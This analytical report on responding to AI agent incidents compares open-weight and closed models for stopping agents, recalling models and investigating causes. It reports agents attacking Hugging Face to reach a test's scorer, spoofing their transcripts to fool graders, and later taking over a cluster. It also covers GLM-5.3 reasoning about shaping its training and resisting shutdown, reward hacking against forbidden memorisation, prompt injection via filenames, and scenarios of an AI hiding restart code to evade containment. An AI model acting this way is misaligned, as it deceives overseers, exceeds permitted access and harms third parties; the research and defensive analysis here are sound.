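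As a precaution, responders can insist on a file format such as Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, this format prevents a file of weights from running code on the user's machine. Responders can also keep the model on a computer with no internet connection, so it cannot send evidence out. To test the model, they can plant known passwords in a sample log and count how many it finds. This test would miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions, so it makes sense to have a model from a different developer read the same logs. Closed models can also have hidden faults, and their customers have fewer ways to look for them.

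Even a sound model can draw wrong conclusions from the logs. Lee writes that Hugging Face found the agents' monologues and pieces of benchmark code mixed with the traces of the attack. Some of the benchmark code looked just like a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. Hugging Face could not tell the two apart and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee thinks this is wiser than trusting a reconstruction of the attack that may include events the agents imagined. If an analysis model repeated an agent's false statement as fact, the mistake would be harder to notice in a tidy timeline.

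An intruder can also leave text meant for the model. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that both autonomous agents and interactive tools are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, an intruder could create a file whose name includes an instruction for any AI system to ignore the next thousand log entries. The name would appear in the logs, and the model might follow the instruction. Hosted and self-hosted models share this weakness. A responder can limit the damage by giving the analysis model only read access to a copy of the logs.

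Checking a model's results catches false entries more easily than omissions. If the model lists a stolen password that was never in the logs, an analyst can find the error by searching for the entry, but if the model misses one, the analyst has nothing to look up. Missing a password is also the more serious mistake, because it may let the intruder back in, whereas a false entry only leads to an unnecessary password change. Cancelling every password the intruder could have reached is therefore safer than relying on the model's list, if the victim can tolerate the disruption.

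### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, to develop and share open security tools and models. The alliance had more than 120 member organisations by 2 September, when the Linux Foundation took it over. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reported that its members include Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

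The alliance has so far mainly produced a collection of tools. Some of those in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published on 4 August, could help people analyse an incident. Uber has released key parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through its reasoning to its use of tools, and runs the system on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Perplexity's Numbat keeps a structured record of what agents do on users' computers. CrowdStrike is fine-tuning a small open NVIDIA model to write searches for investigators, and reports 96% accuracy in its own tests. LangChain is adding a feature that switches to another model when the first one fails, which resembles what Hugging Face had to do by hand.

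It is hard to say how much of this the alliance brought about, because the list mixes new releases with older ones, such as Microsoft's testing toolkit PyRIT, which has been public since 2024. Most of the items are ordinary open source programs rather than models. An organisation can use many of them to monitor agents that run on closed models, so their value doesn't depend on open weights.

The alliance's other product is a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Companies would report AI incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence, and SAFE would make sure affected organisations hear of them promptly. It would also analyse what went wrong and could publish detection rules and tests for others to use. The draft cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. SAFE's rules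 would apply equally to open and closed systems.

SAFE addresses delays that no downloadable model can shorten, such as Services Australia's wait to hear from OpenAI. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Reporting would also depend on the companies that hold the records, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when the Linux Foundation took it over.

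## Stopping an agent and recalling a model

Containing an AI incident can involve three jobs. A victim can protect its own systems while the agent keeps running elsewhere. Someone with control over the agent can stop it. A developer can also recall the model, withdrawing it from all use so that nobody can run another agent on it. Whether the model is open hardly affects how victims protect themselves. It matters more for stopping an agent, and it almost entirely determines whether a developer can recall the model.

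### Who can stop what

An agent has two parts, which may run on different computers. The model determines the agent's next action, and the harness carries it out. Stopping either part stops the agent, at least until the operator replaces that part.

| Lever | What it does | Who holds it if the model is hosted | Who holds it if the operator self-hosts an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys to the victim's systems | Takes away the agent's way in | The victim | The victim |
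| Network blocks | Keep the agent's traffic out | The victim | The victim |
| The agent's accounts on other services, such as email | Stop it acting through them | Those services | Those services |
| The computer running the harness | Stops the agent | The operator, or the cloud company it rents from | The operator, or the cloud company it rents from |
| The account with the model's provider | Stops the agent until it gets another model | The provider | Nobody |
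| The computers running the model | Stop every agent that uses them | The provider, or its cloud company | The operator, or the cloud company it rents from |
| The weights | Stop all use of the model | The developer | Nobody |

Open weights do not change the first four levers. However, the provider can no longer close an account, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, and whoever downloaded the model controls the computers running it.

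These measures also differ in speed and side effects. A victim can block an agent's network address in minutes, but the agent may come back from another one. Closing a provider account affects one customer, while withdrawing a model also affects everyone who uses it honestly.

### An agent run by its own developer

When a developer runs its own closed model as an agent, it controls every means of stopping the agent except those held by the victim and outside services. OpenAI was in this position in July, but it took nine days after learning what its agents had done to shut down every version of the model.

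The victim can't use the developer's controls and may not know which developer to ask. Until Hugging Face learned whose agents were attacking it, it could only defend its own servers and passwords, as it would have against an open-weight model.

A developer can also lose control through careless design. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that nothing in a deployment prevent an emergency shutdown. If something does, the operator has to cut the network, revoke the system's credentials or terminate the infrastructure it runs on instead. For example, a company might let an agent manage the software that staff use to shut agents down. If the agent misbehaved, someone might have to disconnect the machines.

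### An agent on rented computers

Suppose someone rents accelerators from a cloud company, loads Kimi K3 onto them and uses an agent to attack a water company's billing system. The water company can cancel passwords and block the address the commands come from. That address may belong to a small rented machine that runs only the harness. Its provider can stop the agent by switching the machine off, but the attacker can restart the harness on another machine and connect it to the same model.

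To prevent that, investigators have to find the accelerators, which may be with a different cloud company in another country. They also have to persuade that company to cut off a paying customer whose traffic it doesn't read. Moonshot can't help, because the stranger isn't using its service.

Large models are somewhat easier for investigators to trace. Kimi K3 needs so many accelerators that only some companies can host it, and whoever runs it has to pay a large bill. A smaller model running on a desktop computer leaves no such trail. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running a released model if it fits on an unmonitored cluster of computers. It also argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on such a cluster.

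### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open source harness that runs on the user's device, takes instructions through messaging apps, and lets the user choose which model it calls. A documented incident from February 2026 shows who can stop such an agent.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI division, had connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction got lost, and the agent began moving hundreds of emails to the archive and the bin. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it "like I was defusing a bomb". The AI Incident Database's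 *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she had repeatedly told the agent to stop.

A typed instruction to stop goes through the same model that is misbehaving, so it works only if the model acts on it. Killing the program doesn't depend on the model, and Yue stopped the agent this way once she reached the machine. She could perhaps also have used her phone to revoke the agent's access to her email account. If the agent was calling a hosted model, the provider could have stopped it too, but the provider was very unlikely to notice in time.

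In August, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw agent that was running Opus 4.6, a hosted model from Anthropic. The agent had found that an Australian gym-booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this by cancelling the spot of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third. In this case, the site could add the missing check, the user could stop the program, and Anthropic could close the user's account.

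But the user could then connect OpenClaw to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on the same device. Tech Policy Press presents this freedom to switch as good for privacy, because no single provider sees everything a user does. It also makes incidents harder to respond to, because each provider holds only part of the record and closing one account may do little to stop the agent.

Open agent software and open weights therefore have different consequences. OpenClaw's developers can't switch off the copies on people's computers, but a harness does nothing without a model, so a provider can still stop any copy that relies on its service. The public code also lets anyone add a stop command that bypasses the model, which users in Yue's position would want. When the weights are open, no provider can stop the agents that run on them, whether the harness is open or closed. Withdrawing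 a harness would not solve this, because a programmer with the weights can write another one.

Outsiders often don't know who is running an agent. Also in February, an agent using a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. GitHub could suspend such an account without knowing which person or model was behind it, but the agent could still publish elsewhere.

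### Recalling a hosted model

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours. The June order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was removing both models for everyone. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably check the nationality of so many users. The government later relaxed its controls (Fortune, 2026), and access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

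Providers can also withdraw part of a model or go back to an earlier version. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google pausing Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI reverted to an earlier GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. They contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing that model, but it could not have taken back the copies already downloaded.

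Because hosted models are easy to recall, they can be recalled for poor reasons. As Anthropic understood it, the June order was based on a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, Anthropic's customers lost two models for very little gain in safety. But the harm to customers ended when the government reversed its decision.

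Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which uses the Fable shutdown as a case, argues that governance has to cover how to stop AI systems that are already running as well as how to regulate them before release.

### Recalling released weights

The best-known attempt to withdraw released weights came in April 2024, when Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported the following week that the model had spread widely and could effectively never be removed from the internet.

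The withdrawal failed partly because of the licence. According to a post on Hugging Face, Microsoft's researchers had released two of the three versions under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone redistribute them and can't be revoked by the developer. A hosting company, OctoAI, had also put WizardLM-2 on its service almost as soon as Microsoft announced it, so people could use the model without downloading anything. OctoAI published its own toxicity results for the model, one way outsiders made up for the missing test.

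In July 2026, Microsoft took down the official Hugging Face pages for Mage-Flow, a family of models for generating and editing images. Users responded by sharing links to other copies, according to *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*. Mage-Flow has four billion parameters, so at two bytes each, its weights take up eight gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

These cases show that copies can outlast a withdrawal, by at least a week for WizardLM-2, but not how long copies usually last. Measuring that would require searching for copies at regular intervals, and the search would still miss those on private disks. The cases also don't show how well a determined recall would work. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test of the model's output, not because it had found a dangerous ability, and it deleted its own copy without pursuing everyone else's through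 court orders. A recall backed by court orders might remove most public copies of a dangerous model, but nobody could confirm that it had removed the rest.

### Why old copies of a model matter more than old software

Many old versions of software also survive in archives and on neglected computers, long after their developers withdrew them. This is often tolerable because a security flaw usually endangers the person running the program. When Freund found the backdoor in xz, users went back to a safe version to protect themselves, and the bad versions that remained in archives did little harm.

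The same reasoning applies to some faults in models. If an open-weight model tends to delete users' files, most users will want the corrected version as soon as they hear of it. Some won't hear of it, and others will have built products on the old version that would be expensive to change. Tse and colleagues warn that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them.

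A malicious user has no such reason to update. A gang that downloaded a model because it is good at writing ransomware gains nothing from a safer version. The gang's victims are the people at risk, and they have no say in which version the gang runs. The old copy becomes somewhat less useful as defenders fix the software flaws it can find, but only if the victims install those fixes.

### What platforms and cloud companies can do

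Advocates of open models can reply that the websites hosting a model's weights can act as well as its developer. Most people get weights from a few such sites, which can remove them. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal significantly hinders many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can still find a copy. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes a criminal working alone to remove a model's safeguards from a website that offers the resulting model to everyone.

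Platforms don't always use this power consistently. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had labelled it "abliterated for offensive cyber". But in November, Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the same uploader still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. In July, the platform hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

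Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. A model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for that, since defenders also use such copies. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If a platform judged models by their labels, uploaders would mostly respond by choosing less conspicuous names.

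Other sites are designed to make models hard to remove. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through torrents, which let users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. A torrent lasts only while someone keeps sharing the file, so the site's advertised promise that a model "can never be taken down" is too strong. Few people have room to store a model as large as Kimi K3, though nearly anyone could share the smaller Mage-Flow.

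Cloud companies can do more about the largest models, because running one takes a lot of hardware. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that they could suspend access to the hardware that an out-of-control model needs in order to spread. They could act on a complaint even if the developer did not. But they would have to distinguish a dangerous use of GLM-5.3 from thousands of ordinary ones, and they could not stop an attacker who owns the hardware.

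### Stolen weights and slow developers

Closed models could pose the same problem if someone stole their weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats released and leaked weights alike, since the developer can't shut down the systems that others build with them. Bengio and colleagues add that stolen models would on average be more capable than open-weight ones, and that data centres may be unable to keep out the best-resourced attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft.

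Publishing a model's weights gives up control for certain, while theft is only a risk, though it could do as much damage. A thief may also keep the copy private, which leaves fewer people to find. *The Closing Window* concludes that in a similar case, where weights are shared within a limited group, authorities might be able to stop them spreading further. It would be extremely difficult to verify that no one had made another copy.

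The last reply is that a developer's power to stop a model does little good if the developer doesn't use it. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which let its agents keep running after the alarm on 27 June. It shows that closed weights don't guarantee containment, but it isn't a reason to prefer a model that nobody can withdraw.

### Emergency plans

Planners have begun to work out what to do when an AI system is out of control and nobody can simply switch it off. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes containing such a system by taking away what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. In the mildest incidents, the response affects at most one facility. In more serious ones, authorities shut down groups of computers or whole cloud regions and disconnect networks. The last resort is to cut off power and industrial production,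 which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

Gruetzemacher also proposes different responses to accidents and to an AI that deliberately resists control. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a falling stock market, would stop accidents such as a group of agents driving one another into a runaway loop. If an AI resists control, responders would take increasingly severe measures and keep them in force until investigators have verified that the threat is gone.

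The plan's middle level assumes that authorities can reach the infrastructure the AI depends on. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated system might spread across consumer devices instead. An agent based on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights, which would give the developer a chance to catch it. An agent based on an open-weight model could download its weights like anyone else, though it would still need enough computing power to run them.

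Open weights also make it harder to remove a threat after containing it. Unless responders remove it completely, it can return when they lift the restrictions. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many people's devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the emergency seems to be over. If the weights are public, the AI doesn't need to hide them. Only the restart program and the agent's instructions, notes and passwords have to survive, and these could be small enough to fit almost anywhere. Responders would then do better to look for those files, since deleting copies of the model would achieve very little.

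Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. *The Closing Window* disagrees about future systems that can acquire computers, copy themselves and evade shutdown. It says some might spread widely without doing much harm, but expects that a dangerous one would be extraordinarily difficult to stop once somebody had released it. The disagreement may be partly about timing, since Tse and colleagues describe the evidence so far and promise to revise their list of risks if that evidence changes.

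If a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after its release, Tse and colleagues say the response has to come from the wider "ecosystem", chiefly the websites that distribute the weights and the companies that run the model. The framework also cites proposals that developers prepare emergency response plans, but it relies more on caution before release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could still have withdrawn the model. Özcan and colleagues also favour releasing models in tiers, and insist that developers must not release a model at all if they can't do so safely.

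RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It adds that open models make such incidents harder to detect, since people can use and modify them unobserved. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) criticizes most preparations for targeting single threats or hand-picked scenarios, because experts are bad at predicting which threats will occur. It also notes that incident databases sort failures by cause and harm rather than by remedy. An up-to-date list of who can close which accounts and switch off which computers would be useful in almost any scenario.

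*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies regularly rehearse emergencies together. A rehearsal with an open-weight model would have to begin with the computing providers and the websites that host weights, because the developer could not switch the model off.

The United States may be planning mainly for models that their developers can withdraw. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the White House's framework for frontier models would exclude open models, while encouraging companies to share their most capable closed models with the government. The exclusion may be partly practical, since the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to join an American scheme. But early warning is especially valuable when a model can't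 be recalled after release. Lawfare points out that a few weeks' notice may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla to fix flaws that Mythos could find, but preparing for a biological threat takes far longer when it means developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment.

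## Finding the cause of misbehaviour and repairing the model

Stopping an agent does not explain why it misbehaved, and another agent built on the same model may later do the same thing. Access to the model's weights helps outsiders find and correct the cause. Advocates of open models expect this to work as it does with source code, but the comparison is weakest at this stage.

### A fault in code and a fault in weights

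Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open source encryption library that much of the web relied on in 2014. To check that a connection was still open, a computer could send a server a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. If someone sent one word and claimed it was 64 kilobytes long, the server returned the word followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords. The repair was a few lines of code that discard any message whose stated length exceeds its real length, and a programmer can read those lines and see why they work.

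GPT-4o began to flatter its users after an update in April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

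| Step | Heartbleed | Flattery in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Two teams independently found the flaw and could show how to trigger it | Users and outside evaluators noticed that the model praised bad ideas |
| Cause | One missing check, at a known place in the code | Probably several training changes acting together |
| Stopgap | Rebuild OpenSSL without the feature | Change the model's standing instructions |
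| Repair | Add the check | Return to the weights from before the update |
| Test | Send the bad message again | Compare answers over many conversations |
| Side effects | Few, and a programmer can foresee most of them | Users also lost whatever the update had improved |

OpenAI went back to an earlier version instead of correcting the updated weights. A developer can do this only if the fault is recent and the earlier version is acceptable. Otherwise, correcting the fault usually requires more training, and nobody can tell from the changed weights what else that training has altered.

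Developers can sometimes edit a model directly, somewhat as they would edit code. People who make "abliterated" models often find a pattern in the activations that accompanies refusals, then edit the weights to suppress it, without further training. But they find the pattern statistically, by comparing many examples, and learn about side effects only by testing the result. Most behaviours are also less well understood than refusal. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it difficult to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Leaving material out of the training data works better for whole fields, such as dangerous biology, than for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, so even retraining from scratch may not remove an unwanted behaviour.

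### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

The most detailed outside investigation of why an agent misbehaved was of closed models. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026, studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

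OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts for it, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the unauthorised message board. The two sets overlapped, so the combined sample was about 1,300 transcripts, all including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

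The investigators learned a good deal about the immediate causes from the records. The developers of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat, and the message board connected it with hundreds of others in the same position. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted access to the test's scoring program or information about it.

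Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Ignorance was not the cause, since agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

The investigators could not establish why the others were so willing. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why agents sacrificed their own scores to help one another. The investigators could not follow this up because the agreement with OpenAI excluded examining the training.

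Some of the evidence was also false. Agents believed the scoring program would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained fakes. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. A copy of the model would not have helped detect such fakes. An investigator needs a second record that the agent can't reach, such as a log of network traffic on a separate machine.

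Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters hindered the analysis until OpenAI switched them off, as Anthropic's filters had hindered the work at Hugging Face. The agents also sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. When one attacker used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, the agent summarising the episode failed to make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

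### OpenAI's terms and the objections to them

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or what fixes OpenAI planned. It also covered only events up to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later takeover of an OpenAI research cluster.

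OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

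Critics said the team was far too small and the period too short, and that the investigators had missed the main question because they were barred from asking how the behaviour arose. They objected to using one of the suspect models to read the evidence, since a model inclined to help other agents might also protect them. Some said the investigation was not independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite the same people back. They wanted something closer to an official air-crash investigation, required by law if necessary.

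The objection about scope is hard to answer, because the report describes what the agents did much better than it explains why they did it. The objection about editing is weaker as a criticism of this report. Nobody has shown that OpenAI changed a finding, but readers have to trust METR that it didn't. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they asked for it.

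The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Containing the model this way prevented the most direct experiment, which would have been to put it in the same situation again and change one detail at a time.

### What an investigator needs

Before it began this work, METR had proposed what outside investigators should be able to do after a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the proposals, and the table below compares them with the three kinds of access and with what METR got at OpenAI.

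| Request | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Fully open model | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model and try to reproduce the behaviour | While the provider allows it | Yes | Yes | Not the main model |
| Read full transcripts of the incident | If the operator or provider shares them | If the operator shares them | If the operator shares them | About 1,300 |
| Interview staff | If they agree | If they agree | If they agree | Nine researchers |
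| Search the training data for similar behaviour | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it | Yes | No |
| Retrain without part of the data and compare | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it | Yes, given enough computing power | No |

Publishing the weights meets only the first request. Transcripts belong to whoever ran the agent, and an operator that self-hosts a model may have kept none. Even a fully open release may lack records that an investigator needs. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. An investigator would want to see those attempts and their scores, as well as the text the model learned from.

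METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It had documented 44 incidents at several developers by May, so companies would have to choose which ones to investigate fully.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

In October 2026 two groups of outsiders found worrying behaviour in Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. While reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests at Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect its own future training, although nothing in the tests mentioned training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes examples in which the model reasoned that "dishonest hacks could poison training data" and described resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced".

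In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning, behaving well during training so that training wouldn't change its goals, then pursuing them afterwards. So far this is a warning sign, with no known victims.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model reasoned more and more about how its graders worked. Researchers can't confirm this from the finished model. Højmark and Newman argue that evaluators need to study such reasoning throughout training, not only in the final version. A developer can do this with its own models. OpenAI, for instance, reports that by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was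 being tested.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the second finding, which came from the AI security company Irregular's tests of the official weights. Irregular planted flaws in open source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model was helped by recalling the original code from memory. This broke no rule, but the test therefore measured memory as well as skill. In separate tests, Irregular expressly forbade the model to write out code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers.

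Irregular suspects a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by evading a rule that the task depends on. It warns that rewarding such answers in training could reinforce this behaviour. To test the reward-hacking explanation, an outsider would need to know which programs were in the training data and whether Z.ai's scoring penalised the model for breaking instructions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the data specific to GLM-5.3 as undisclosed.

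Someone using a hosted service could have made both findings without looking inside the model, provided the service returned the model's reasoning in readable form. Irregular had already seen closed models draw on memorised code. Open weights let any laboratory follow up by repeating the tests on exactly the same version, searching its activations for a pattern that accompanies rule-breaking, or trying to train the behaviour away.

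Outsiders can also compare successive releases. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by applying GLM-5.2's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. If GLM-5.2 reasoned about its own training much less often in the same tests, the added training would be the most likely cause of the difference, though the comparison would not identify which tasks or rewards were responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to GLM-5.3 would presumably require Z.ai's cooperation.

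### Replaying an incident with a closed model

The UK's AI Security Institute was able to run controlled experiments on a closed model after an incident in its own tests. In July it had set several models the same cybersecurity challenge, 122 times in all. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes the institute's finding that in ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In one, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose developer rejected the code.

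AISI then replayed the situation with some details changed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported in October that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when AISI asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. These results are evidence against the explanation that the model had simply mistaken a real person for part of an exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

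AISI did not need the weights for this because it had the original transcripts, its own test environment and permission to use Mythos 5. It could rerun its own incident, while METR's team had spent six days in the developer's offices without being able to run the main model. Being able to run a model matters more than being able to download it when investigating what triggers a behaviour.

But AISI is a government body that Anthropic has reason to cooperate with. A university group without Anthropic's approval could not check the result, and nobody outside Anthropic could repeat it if the company retired the model. The replay also didn't show what in the training had produced the behaviour. Apollo couldn't determine this for GLM-5.3 either, even though the model's weights are open.

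Developers can search for similar cases on a scale that outsiders can't match. AISI checked about 40,000 of its past transcripts for signs of similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. After a different set of incidents, Anthropic scanned its own records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four cases Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. In all four, an evaluation partner's faulty set-up had connected Claude to the real internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Part of the repair was to correct the set-up, which requires no change to any model.

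### When outsiders correct a model themselves

Sometimes only outsiders will correct a behaviour, because the developer doesn't regard it as a fault. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government or repeated the official position on them. The following month, the search company Perplexity published a corrected version called R1 1776. In *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), Perplexity said that experts had identified about 300 censored topics and that it had trained the model further on 40,000 prompts. It reported that the new model answered freely and reasoned about as well as the original.

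This is what one would expect from the comparison with open source software. Perplexity, an outsider, disagreed with DeepSeek, changed its model without permission and released the result to everyone. If DeepSeek had kept the model on its own servers, Perplexity could only have asked DeepSeek to change it.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. The correction to a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model held up well at full precision. But in a quantised copy, which many people use because it needs less memory, the tool again found refusals that followed the Chinese government's line. Unlike a correct software patch, which still works after the file is compressed, a repair to a model can fail when the model is quantised, so whoever makes the repair has to test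 the smaller copies too.

Rager and colleagues' work also shows that fully open models let researchers check how many forbidden topics a tool can find. They first tried their tool on Tülu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data. From this data they knew that the model had learned to refuse 36 topics, and the tool found 31 of them. No comparable list exists for R1, so nobody can say how many forbidden topics Perplexity's experts missed.

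R1 1776 corrected a behaviour that was easy to recognise from the model's answers. Outsiders would find it harder to correct GLM-5.3's rule-breaking, because training that punishes visible violations might only teach the model to hide them. Anyone with the weights can also undo a correction by fine-tuning the model again.

### Why repairs do not spread

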